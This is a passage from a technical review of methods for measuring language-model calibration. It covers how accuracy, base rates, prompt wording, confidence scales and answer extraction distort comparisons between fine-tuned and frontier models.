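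Averaging repeated runs helps less in forecasting than in programming. A programming problem has a fixed solution, so averaging can remove nearly all the randomness that comes from the model. A real event happens only once, so even if two models each give the same forecasts on every run, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula gives a positive standard deviation, which only testing on more events can reduce.

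Some differences are large enough for a small test to detect. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing computer tasks before attempting them. On 100 tasks, the large open model GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, while two models with 9 billion parameters did worse, scoring between 0.30 and 0.40. Each model was predicting its own success, so the outcomes differed between models and $s$ was probably well above 0.2. Even if $s$ was 0.4, the smallest gap is more than two standard errors. On a second set of 89 tasks, GLM-5.2 was again the least overconfident, overestimating its success rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 24 and 41 for the other two models.

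Consistent results across several tests can also support a gain that no single test establishes. For example, four independent tests that each show a lead of one standard error give a combined lead of two standard errors. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested small models trained by reinforcement learning, most showed no significant improvement over their common starting model. DeepScaleR was an exception, with higher average accuracy than the starting model on all six mathematics tests.

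The two Polymarket tests of Lightning Rod Labs' models can be combined in this way if the question is whether the company's training tends to beat OpenAI's reasoning models of the time. Weighting the leads over o1 and o3 by their precision gives an average lead of 0.010, with a standard error of 0.005. This average is two standard errors above zero, which is no stronger evidence than the larger test provides alone, because 251 questions add little to 1,265. A third test with about 3,000 independent questions, run by someone else, would add much more.

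## Accuracy and base rates: why a weaker model can have the lower calibration error

A test with many thousands of questions would show which of two models has the lower calibration error, but that model could still be the less accurate one. The constant forecaster is again the extreme case. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses it to argue that calibration alone is a poor criterion.

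Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer, while a stronger model is right 90% of the time and always states 97%.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Binned calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.240 |
| Stronger | 90% | 97% | 0.07 | 0.095 |

The weaker model has a lower calibration error but a much worse Brier score. Overconfidence adds only 0.005 to the stronger model's Brier score, and stating 90% confidence instead would remove that penalty.

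The stronger model's lead comes from accuracy alone, since neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This separation is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a forecaster that always states the same confidence and 1 for perfect separation. It complements the calibration error because it does not depend on the level of confidence, so halving every stated probability leaves it unchanged.

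Real results can come close to the constant forecaster. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of computing a model's confidence in a factual claim from the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording under "factual" and "non-factual" instructions, using the same claims in eight languages. The calibration error was 0.158 in English but only 0.060 in Hindi and 0.064 in Thai. The AUROC was 0.78 in English, 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. So the method looked best calibrated in the two languages where it could barely tell true claims from false ones. Its Brier scores in those languages, 0.248 and 0.246, were just below the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get.

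The untrained model that Turtel and colleagues started from is a milder case. Its calibration error was about the same as o1's, but its Brier score was clearly worse. Both models forecast the same events, so o1's lead on the Brier score must come almost entirely from being better at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

### Accuracy as a confounder

When models state confidence in their own answers, accuracy enters the calibration error directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, start from a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$:

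$$\text{ECE} = |a-q| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

If the model is overconfident, the calibration error is $q-a$, and every extra right answer reduces it. The Brier score also improves with accuracy whenever $q$ is above one half. Two models that state confidence in the same way therefore get different scores if one is more accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that fits this formula almost perfectly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correct answers. The model got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. On six other datasets it averaged 53.9% right, with a calibration error of 0.46. In both cases the calibration error equals the error rate, as it would for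 a model that practically always states 100% confidence.

Yang and colleagues tested how far accuracy distorts comparisons between real models. They used eight pairs of open models or settings, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, or Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Each pair answered five sets of questions, and they measured confidence in three ways: a stated number, the probability of the token for "True", and agreement among ten answers. Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, differences in accuracy and differences in calibration error had a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate model usually had the lower calibration error.

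Their framework, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), then recalculates each comparison in three ways. The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The distribution-aligned view keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other model's. In the candidate-aligned view, both models judge the same pool of answers, one from each model. The table gives the calibration error of the two Llama models' stated confidence on TriviaQA, where the small model got 59.9% right and the large one 79.1%.

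| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 0.299 | 0.189 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.299 | 0.295 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.236 | 0.188 |

The large model's lead of 0.110 disappeared under the first two controls and shrank to 0.048 under the third. On FreshQA, another set of factual questions, its lead of 0.179 became a deficit of 0.047 after reweighting. Of 720 controlled comparisons, 265 reversed the original ranking, and reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points. Many of these reversals could be due to chance. In 86 of 120 cases, at least one of the three views reversed the ranking by calibration error, but only 31 cases had a reversal in which both intervals excluded zero.

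Two of the controls can also make perfectly calibrated models look miscalibrated. Suppose a weaker model is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, while a stronger one is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the stronger model's answers to 60% accuracy gives it a calibration error of 0.30, so the weaker model looks better. Now suppose the stronger model also gets everything right that the weaker one does. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. The instance-aligned view uses only these 70 questions, on which each model's accuracy is 86%. The weaker model then has an error of 0.26 and the stronger one 0.04, so the stronger model looks better.

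Both views select or weight questions by outcome, which nobody knows when the model states its confidence. Matta and colleagues do the same when they point out that a calibrated model looks miscalibrated on just the questions it got wrong, as would any model that stated a confidence above zero. Reweighting assumes that if a model faced questions it found harder, its confidence on right answers would stay the same, and so would its confidence on wrong answers. That is reasonable for a model that states nearly 100% on every question, as many untuned models do, but wrong for a model whose confidence falls on hard questions, as it is supposed to after a successful fine-tune. The number of reversals is therefore a poor guide to how often the original rankings were mistaken. The formula and the correlation are much firmer evidence that accuracy distorts the rankings.

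The candidate-aligned view avoids this problem because both models judge the same answers with the same outcomes. It measures a slightly different skill, judging answers rather than producing them, and a model may rate its own answers higher. Forecasting tests have the same advantage by design because everyone forecasts the same events.

Between two overconfident models, this confound favours the more accurate one, which will usually be the frontier model, but the reverse can happen. When Yang and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers on FreshQA, Llama 8B was right 32.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.141, while Llama 70B was right 49.3% of the time and had an error of 0.235. The small model also had the better Brier score, 0.219 against 0.285. It would have scored 0.218 by always stating 32.1%, so on these questions its measured confidence did no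 better than its average accuracy used as a constant. All the models in the study were open, and none had been fine-tuned to state its confidence. A fine-tuned model can get a lower calibration error than a more accurate model by learning only one number, its average accuracy, and lowering its average confidence to match.

### What a model learns from the test's own source

That one number can account for most of a calibration error. However the bins are drawn, the error is never smaller than the gap between the average stated probability and the overall frequency:

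$$\text{ECE} \ge |\bar p-\bar y|$$

A model whose forecasts average 40% on questions that resolve "yes" 30% of the time has a calibration error of at least 0.10. Training can remove that 0.10 merely by teaching the model the base rate of "yes", which lowers its forecasts. If the base rate is 18.8%, as in the Metaculus tournament before Mantic's first test, someone who knows only that rate can forecast 18.8% on every question and get a Brier score of 0.153, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

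Questions from one source have finer regularities too. Turtel and colleagues quote a Polymarket question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron. A model that has seen the outcomes of many such questions can learn how often they resolve "yes" without learning anything about Trump or Ukraine. Turtel and colleagues placed every test forecast after the last training outcome, which kept future events out of the training data, but the model could still learn the habits of Polymarket's question writers. Training on 10,000 Polymarket questions alone cut the model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.067. Adding 100,000 generated questions and averaging seven runs cut it only to 0.062. These results are consistent with the model having learned most of its calibration from the same source as the test questions, although the differences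 are too small to prove it.

In question answering, the equivalent of the base rate is how hard the questions typically are. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, separated this from the rest of what a model learns. They sampled ten answers to each training question from GPT-4.1-mini and recorded the level of agreement, meaning how often the most common answer appeared. They then looked up how accurate the model had been at each level of agreement and fine-tuned it to state that accuracy as its confidence. In a second version, they trained the model to state the level of agreement itself.

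| Test | Error before | Error, trained on agreement | Error, trained on observed accuracy | AUROC before | AUROC, trained on agreement | AUROC, trained on observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, academic subjects | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

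The model learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones both with and without the lookup. The lookup reduced the calibration error to almost zero but did not reliably improve the AUROC. It converted the model's scores into probabilities for those particular datasets.

Fine-tuned models learn more than a base rate. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports an even larger change, with the correlation between confidence and accuracy on test questions rising from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Part of that increase may come from a difference in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models wrote theirs out, while a linear probe (a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations) read it from the trained ones. But a model that gave the same confidence on every question could not have produced a correlation of 0.73.

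### Unfamiliar questions

Testing a model on questions from a different source shows how much of its calibration gain depended on the original source. Suppose a training set is half easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and half hard questions, which it gets right 30% of the time. If the model states 60% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated on this mixture, but its calibration error on the hard questions alone is 0.30.

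Damani and colleagues ran such a test with several methods. Their own, RLCR, rewards the model for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. They also trained two separate predictors, a full language model used as a classifier and a linear probe, on the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness. All the methods were trained on HotpotQA, and the "new" columns average the results on the six other datasets.

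| Method | Error, HotpotQA | Error, new | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The probe comes about as close as a trained method can to always predicting the base rate. Its calibration error on HotpotQA looks respectable, but its Brier score there was 0.24, and using the model's 63.0% accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have scored slightly better, at 0.23. On new questions, the probe was hardly better calibrated than the untrained model.

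Some of what the RLCR model learned carried over to new questions. Its AUROC was the same, and its calibration error was half the untrained model's, but that was still seven times its error on HotpotQA. Its HotpotQA error of 0.03 may be so low partly because of how Damani and colleagues built the dataset. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, each in a third of the questions, and a model can learn from 20,000 examples how often it succeeds in each case.

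Steyvers and colleagues found similar results. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on their three datasets together and tested it on three new ones. The calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The AUROC improved by 0.04 to 0.06 on all three. When they added a second training task, in which the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, the errors fell to between 0.13 and 0.15, but the error on TruthfulQA was still higher than the 0.10 measured before training.

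Unfamiliar difficulty can harm calibration as much as an unfamiliar subject. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model trained with RLCR on mathematics. The model was underconfident on the easier MATH-500 problems, while on the harder MinervaMath problems its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 percentage points. A model that had learned the average difficulty of its training problems would make the same errors. On NQOpen, a set of factual questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 points. A preliminary round of supervised training reduced the calibration error on NQOpen from 0.52 to 0.31, which is still very large.

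No published comparison with frontier models cleanly tests calibration against the truth in this way. Turtel and colleagues tested only on Polymarket. Afifi and colleagues report that training reduced calibration error by 30 to 40% in every variant they ran, such as from 0.099 to 0.065 with the market price visible and from 0.170 to 0.103 without the price or web search. These variants differ in the information the model receives, but all use Polymarket questions. Mantic's newer fine-tune comes closest, because its test questions came from different sources than its training questions, but its published result is a log score.

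### One fixed task

Many users benefit from a model that is well calibrated because it has learned their base rates. A company that sorts the same kind of support request every day, for example, needs probabilities that are right for those requests.

In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given the reader's earlier reactions. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 57,185 cases cut its calibration error from 0.200 to 0.006 on 13,759 cases from other readers. Sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 0.006 on a test of that size, so the test can't distinguish the tuned model from a perfectly calibrated one.

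Before fine-tuning, the model had a Brier score of 0.294. About 61% of the reactions were likes, and predicting a 61% chance of a like every time would have scored about 0.238, so the base rate alone explains a good part of the improvement. But the tuned model scored 0.162, its accuracy rose from 54% to 76%, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.83, so it had also learned a great deal about the site's readers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model that Schwager and colleagues ran without reasoning or task training, was right 69% of the time. The small model is the better choice for this task as long as the readers and comments stay much the same.

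It is a mistake to describe such a gain as a general improvement in the model's ability to tell what it knows. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of self-knowledge by training models to predict whether their own or another model's answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did itself, probably because it knew more of the answers. When the models saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well.

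Their stronger evidence comes from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the past results of eight models. When it predicted the correctness of Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight, its calibration error was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own token confidence. By learning which kinds of questions and answers tend to go wrong, a small model can thus be better calibrated about a larger model's answers than the larger model is, even without access to its internal states. That skill carried over well to new models but less well to new datasets. On a new dataset, the small model needed a correction fitted to 5% of the questions, roughly 700, before its calibration error matched that of a predictor trained on that dataset.

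## Controlled experiments on how confidence is asked for and read

A model's calibration error also depends on how researchers ask for its confidence and how they read the reply. Several recent experiments kept the model the same and varied only the text before the answer, the confidence scale, the speaker who appears to have given the answer, or a few words of the request. The resulting shifts are often as large as the leads in the published comparisons, and some are much larger.

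### The text before the answer

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, controlled the measurement most tightly. They gave five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, which makes 20 combinations of roughly 700 to 1,200 questions each. Each model wrote a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the mark of right or wrong fixed, and computed the token confidence of the same guess after different prompts. (They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that longer answers did not score lower just for being longer.)

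| Text before the guess | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 15% | 0.57 |
| The question and a request for a short guess | 56% | 0.72 |
| The original prompt, with a request for a guess and a probability | 73% | 0.76 |

The low figure in the top row probably has more to do with the wording of the reply than with uncertainty about the answer. After a bare question, a chat model tends to begin with a full sentence, so it gives a one-word reply a low probability even when the sentence would contain the same answer. But the AUROC also changes, and it depends only on the order of the confidences, so the prompt affects which answers look more reliable than others as well as the general level of confidence.

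Researchers often ask whether a model's stated confidence or its token confidence is better calibrated. When token confidence was read after the bare question, the two calibration errors differed by 0.304 on average. Reading it after the original prompt instead changed this difference by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this switch reversed which signal was better calibrated, and the intervals for the difference excluded zero under both prompts. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

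The average calibration error of the token confidence was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308). Token confidence was nearly always too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt, so the better choice depended on accuracy. An average confidence of 73% is far closer than 15% to the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time, but 15% is closer if the model is right 30% of the time. The original prompt gave the lower calibration error in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. Fine-tuning that raises accuracy could therefore change which reading looks best, even if it didn't change any of the confidences.

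Changing the estimator of calibration error moved the difference between the two signals by only 0.005 to 0.027. But the errors here were large, averaging 0.3 to 0.4, and the choice of estimator matters more when errors are much smaller, as they are after a successful fine-tune.

However, the headline result depends on starting from the bare question, which is an extreme baseline. If the comparison starts from the request for a short guess, switching to the original prompt moves the difference between the signals by 0.113, and none of the reversals is statistically clear. The shift also mostly disappeared in multiple-choice tests, where even the simplest prompt told the model to reply with one letter. The shift there was 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on the two datasets. Token confidence is therefore easier to compare across papers on multiple-choice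 benchmarks than in free text.

Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies that compared stated confidence with token probabilities or agreement between samples, using 15 methods in all. Nine of the methods took the token probabilities or agreement from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six took them from one that did. For four of the 15, Kim and Kang had to infer whether the prompt asked for confidence because the paper did not specify it.

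A correction fitted with one prompt also failed with another. Kim and Kang fitted recalibration maps to the token confidences using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never slopes downward. When each map was used with the prompt it was fitted on, the average Brier score was 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt. Swapping the maps raised both scores to about 0.32, worse than stating 50% for every answer. A company that recalibrates a model's token confidence and later edits the prompt may need to refit the map.

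### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Stated confidence can be collected without token probabilities, but it is often nearly constant. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The larger models that Dai and Wang tested varied their answers more, but still relied on a few round values. Gemini 3.1 Pro most often gave 100, and those answers were 79% accurate, compared with 78% for the model overall, so a stated confidence of 100 gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

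Dai and Wang then changed only the confidence scale in the prompt, trying ranges from 0–5 to 0–100, and converted the replies to probabilities. Every model had its lowest calibration error on the 0–20 scale, and no model's accuracy varied by more than a percentage point across the scales.

| Model | Calibration error, 0–100 scale | Calibration error, 0–20 scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
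| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, so comparing them on one scale is fairly safe here. Mixing scales can hide a difference between models. Llama 4 Maverick on the 0–20 scale ties with GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale, although GPT-5.2 is better by 0.03 whenever both use the same scale.

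It is less clear whether the shorter scale improves the confidence scores themselves. These errors were calculated with equal-width bins, which are unreliable when scores cluster at round numbers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 0–20 scale reduced GPT-5.2's error from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. Llama 4 Maverick's error shows the same pattern. Most of the gain for these two models may therefore come from how the scores fall into bins.

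Dai and Wang's main evidence is a ratio from signal detection theory that measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task. A ratio of 1 means the confidence uses all the available information. With the 0–20 scale, the ratio rose for every model, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. Someone else should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these figures, because some of the published numbers conflict. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it cannot exceed about 0.62 if the model gives its highest value to two thirds of its answers and those answers are hardly more accurate than the rest.

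The models handled unusual ranges less well. On a scale from 60 to 100, where the prompt defined 60 as no confidence at all, GPT-5.2's calibration error doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. The models gave numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21% of Qwen3-30B's fell well outside the permitted range. A developer could train a small model to use such a scale properly, and a competing model without that training would then look much worse than it does with percentages.

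### Whose answer it is

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's turn. They then asked for confidence in three ways.

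| How they asked | Extra calibration error for the model's "own" answer, six open models | The same, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | 0.098 | 0.077 |
| A percentage | 0.179 | 0.087 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.261 | 0.113 |

The effect varied widely between models. When asked for a percentage, Qwen3-30B had 0.347 more calibration error for answers in the assistant's turn, while Llama 3.1 70B had only 0.020 more, which could be due to chance. Calibration error was also higher for these answers on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, by an average of 0.06 to 0.18.

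These figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made each model rate all four options, so three quarters of the answers labelled as its own were wrong, and many were answers it would never have chosen. When the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, the four confidences totalled between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, although only one option could be right. The two versions of the percentage request also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" and "the answer").

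Kim and Kang found a smaller effect without saying who wrote each answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, it stated 4.4 percentage points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer. They also found that stated confidence depends on spelling. The models stated 11 points more confidence in a correct answer in the dataset's standard form than in another accepted form of the same answer. The average difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was only about 6 points.

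The chat labels also affect token confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the labels raised instruction-tuned models' average calibration error by about 0.03. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 0.118 without them and 0.167 with them. People running an open model can leave the labels out, but users of a closed model's chat API usually cannot.

Forecasting tests avoid part of this problem because a forecaster states the probability of an event, so there is no answer to attribute to anyone. Attribution matters more in question answering, especially if the fine-tuned model judges answers supplied in the prompt while the frontier model rates answers it has just written.

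### A few words in the request

In April 2025 the data company Scale AI examined why OpenAI's o3 seemed much better calibrated than earlier reasoning models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured o3's root-mean-square calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

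On GSM8K, o3 got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. Han and colleagues added a few words to the prompt, asking the model to explain its confidence score as well as its answer. o3's average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error dropped to 9%, with its accuracy almost unchanged at 96.9%. o3 still did not explain its confidence, but the extra words eliminated most of its confidence scores below 50%. The calibration errors of o4-mini, o3-mini and o1 stayed at 3% to 4% with both prompts.

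The change of prompt did not affect the models equally, so its effect does not cancel out when they are compared. The gap between o3 and o4-mini was 21 percentage points with one prompt and 6 with the other. The order of the models stayed the same, but a fine-tune with an error of 15% would have beaten o3 under the original prompt and lost to it under the revised one.

Han and colleagues also replaced the stated confidences on Humanity's Last Exam with random numbers between 0 and 100. o3's calibration error was 34% with its own confidences and 36% with the random ones, which is not a significant difference. o1 had an error of 83%, with an average stated confidence of 93% and only 8% of its answers right. o3's error was lower mainly because it spread its confidence over the whole scale on a test where it got only a fifth of the questions right.

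A longer addition to the prompt can have some of the same effect as training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If a model declined to answer, the researchers then asked for its best guess, so that every question had an answer and a confidence level.

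On PopQA, which asks about often obscure people and works, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.172 with a plain request for confidence and 0.104 with the points and principles. Its Brier score improved from 0.218 to 0.186. The prompt could also change the answers, so this experiment does not isolate confidence as cleanly as Kim and Kang's. But the 0.068 drop in calibration error required no training, and it is more than twice the lead over o1 that Turtel and colleagues reported for their fine-tuned model.

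### When confidence barely moves

In other experiments, stated confidence changed little when the instruction to answer was reworded. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked 11 models the same questions with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidences only where the models gave equivalent answers. Across the versions, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of about 1 percentage point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and about 2 points on PopQA. These versions changed only the request for an answer, whereas Dai and Wang's scales and Scale AI's extra words changed the request for confidence.

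A model can also easily produce stable confidences that don't depend on its answers, for example by writing 95 every time. On PopQA, the stated confidences that Xia and colleagues collected changed very little even when the model gave an answer with a different meaning, and their average calibration error was 0.61.

The best evidence that frontier models' stated confidence is stable across prompts comes from *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a study of the built-in web search of four closed models. Kale tested the effect of the prompt on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that their stated confidences were highly consistent. This supports using confidence to sort answers, for instance to decide which ones a person should check. It gives less support to comparisons of calibration error, which can change between prompts even when the confidences are highly correlated.

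Suppose that a model answers three equally large groups of questions and gets 60%, 70% and 80% of them right. With one wording it states 70%, 80% and 90%, which gives a calibration error of 0.10. With another wording it states 60%, 70% and 80%, and the error is zero. The correlation between the two sets of confidences is exactly 1, because every number has moved by the same amount. More generally, if the new confidence is

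$$c' = a + b\,c \qquad (b>0)$$

then the correlation with the old confidence $c$ is 1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The AUROC doesn't change either, since the order of the answers is the same. Calibration error depends on the level of the numbers, and $a$ and $b$ determine the level.

A correlation somewhat below 1 also leaves room for sizeable differences on single questions. If the confidences have a standard deviation $\sigma$ under both wordings and a correlation $r$, their difference has a standard deviation of

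$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 15 percentage points and a correlation of 0.86, this comes to about 8 points, even if the average confidence is the same for both. To show that a calibration result holds under a new prompt, a study should therefore report the calibration error under each wording. The standard deviation that Xia and colleagues use is more informative here than a correlation, because it changes when all the confidences move together.

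Kale also found that web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91% but increased its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17, which Kale attributes to overconfidence. Overconfidence alone cannot produce an error of 0.17 in a model that is wrong 9% of the time, since even 100% confidence in every answer would give only 0.09. Either GPT-5 was underconfident in many of its answers or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different questions. The results for the other three models have the same problem.

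### The advantage of a familiar format

In a typical comparison, developers train the small model on thousands of examples that use a particular prompt, confidence scale and output format, then test both models with that same setup. The frontier model hasn't been trained on this setup, so its score reflects both how well it can judge its own uncertainty and how well it responds to the setup.

Training on a format can improve calibration without making a model better at judging uncertainty. An untrained model may write 95 by default, regardless of how accurate its answers are at that value. Fine-tuning on thousands of scored examples can teach it what accuracy 95 should correspond to on this scale and for these questions. The results for o3 and GPT-5 mini suggest that some closed models could improve similarly with a different prompt, although the size of the gain will vary by model.

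Nobody seems to have measured this advantage directly. The nearest evidence is from Kim and Kang, who had each model answer the same questions with two different prompts, producing two sets of answers. Measured after the bare question, the two sets had almost the same average token confidence. Measured after the first prompt, the first set's token confidence was 19 percentage points higher than the second's. Together with the recalibration maps that failed after a change of prompt, this suggests that confidence can fit one format closely and another badly.

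The experiment does not prove that fine-tuned models have the same weakness. A recalibration map is a fixed formula that turns one number into another, while a fine-tuned model processes the whole prompt and may apply what it has learned to a new wording. The experiment also used models not specially trained for calibration.

Researchers could test this directly with little effort by running both models on the same questions, once with the trained format and once with a new one, such as a 0–20 scale and a reworded request. The figures in this table are invented.

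| Model | Calibration error, trained format | Calibration error, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Frontier model | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With these results, the fine-tune would lead by 0.06 in its own format and trail by 0.01 in the other. The 0.07 difference would be due to the trained format, and a claim of generally better calibration would fail. If the fine-tune still led by about 0.05 in the new format, the claim would be much stronger. It would be better to test several new formats, since any one could be unusually good or bad for either model. Such tests are uncommon, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that researchers rarely report calibration and robustness to prompt changes for the same models on the same examples.

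A company that sends every request through one fixed prompt can benefit from a trained format, but it should test again after any change to the prompt.

Format matters most when a lead is small. Turtel and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a calibration error 0.031 lower than o1's, and changing only the confidence scale moved GPT-5.2's error by about that much in Dai and Wang's experiment. Foresight-32B's lead of 0.10 over GPT-5 is larger than the effects of scale and added instructions on the GPT models in these experiments. However, the experiments all used question answering, and the size of the effects in forecasting is unknown.

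## Answer extraction, missing answers and marking

A model that has trained on a test's format has a further advantage, because the test's software can read its replies. Before calculating a calibration error, a program has to find the answer and the confidence in the model's text. Then a rule, a person or another model has to mark the answer right or wrong. Both steps sometimes fail, and may fail more often for one model than the other.

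### How a missed answer becomes a confident mistake

An answer extractor is the program that finds the model's answer in its output, usually with a short list of text patterns. On a multiple-choice question, it might look for a letter inside an answer box (the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`), then a letter after "the answer is", then a line containing only a letter. If no pattern matches, the software typically marks the question wrong. If it also extracted a high confidence, the model appears to have made a confident mistake.

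Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are right. Its calibration error is zero. If the extractor fails to read 10 of the right answers and they are marked wrong, the measured calibration error rises to 0.10. The Brier score nearly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.17, although the model's answers and confidences haven't changed.

Misses of this kind always lower the measured accuracy, so they bias the result toward overconfidence. They can also make an underconfident model look better calibrated than it is. If the model had stated 80% in each of those 100 answers, its true calibration error would be 0.10 and its measured error would be zero.

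For an overconfident model, the effect depends on how well calibrated it was to begin with. Let $f$ be the share of replies that the extractor can't read, $c$ the confidence attached to them, and $e$ the calibration error on the rest. Counting the unread replies as wrong gives

$$\text{measured error} = (1-f)\,e + f c = e + f(c-e)$$

If a model states 90% confidence and 5% of its replies can't be read and are marked wrong, a true calibration error of 0.02 is measured as 0.064, and a true error of 0.20 as 0.235. The same share of unread replies adds more error for the better-calibrated model, 0.044 compared with 0.035.

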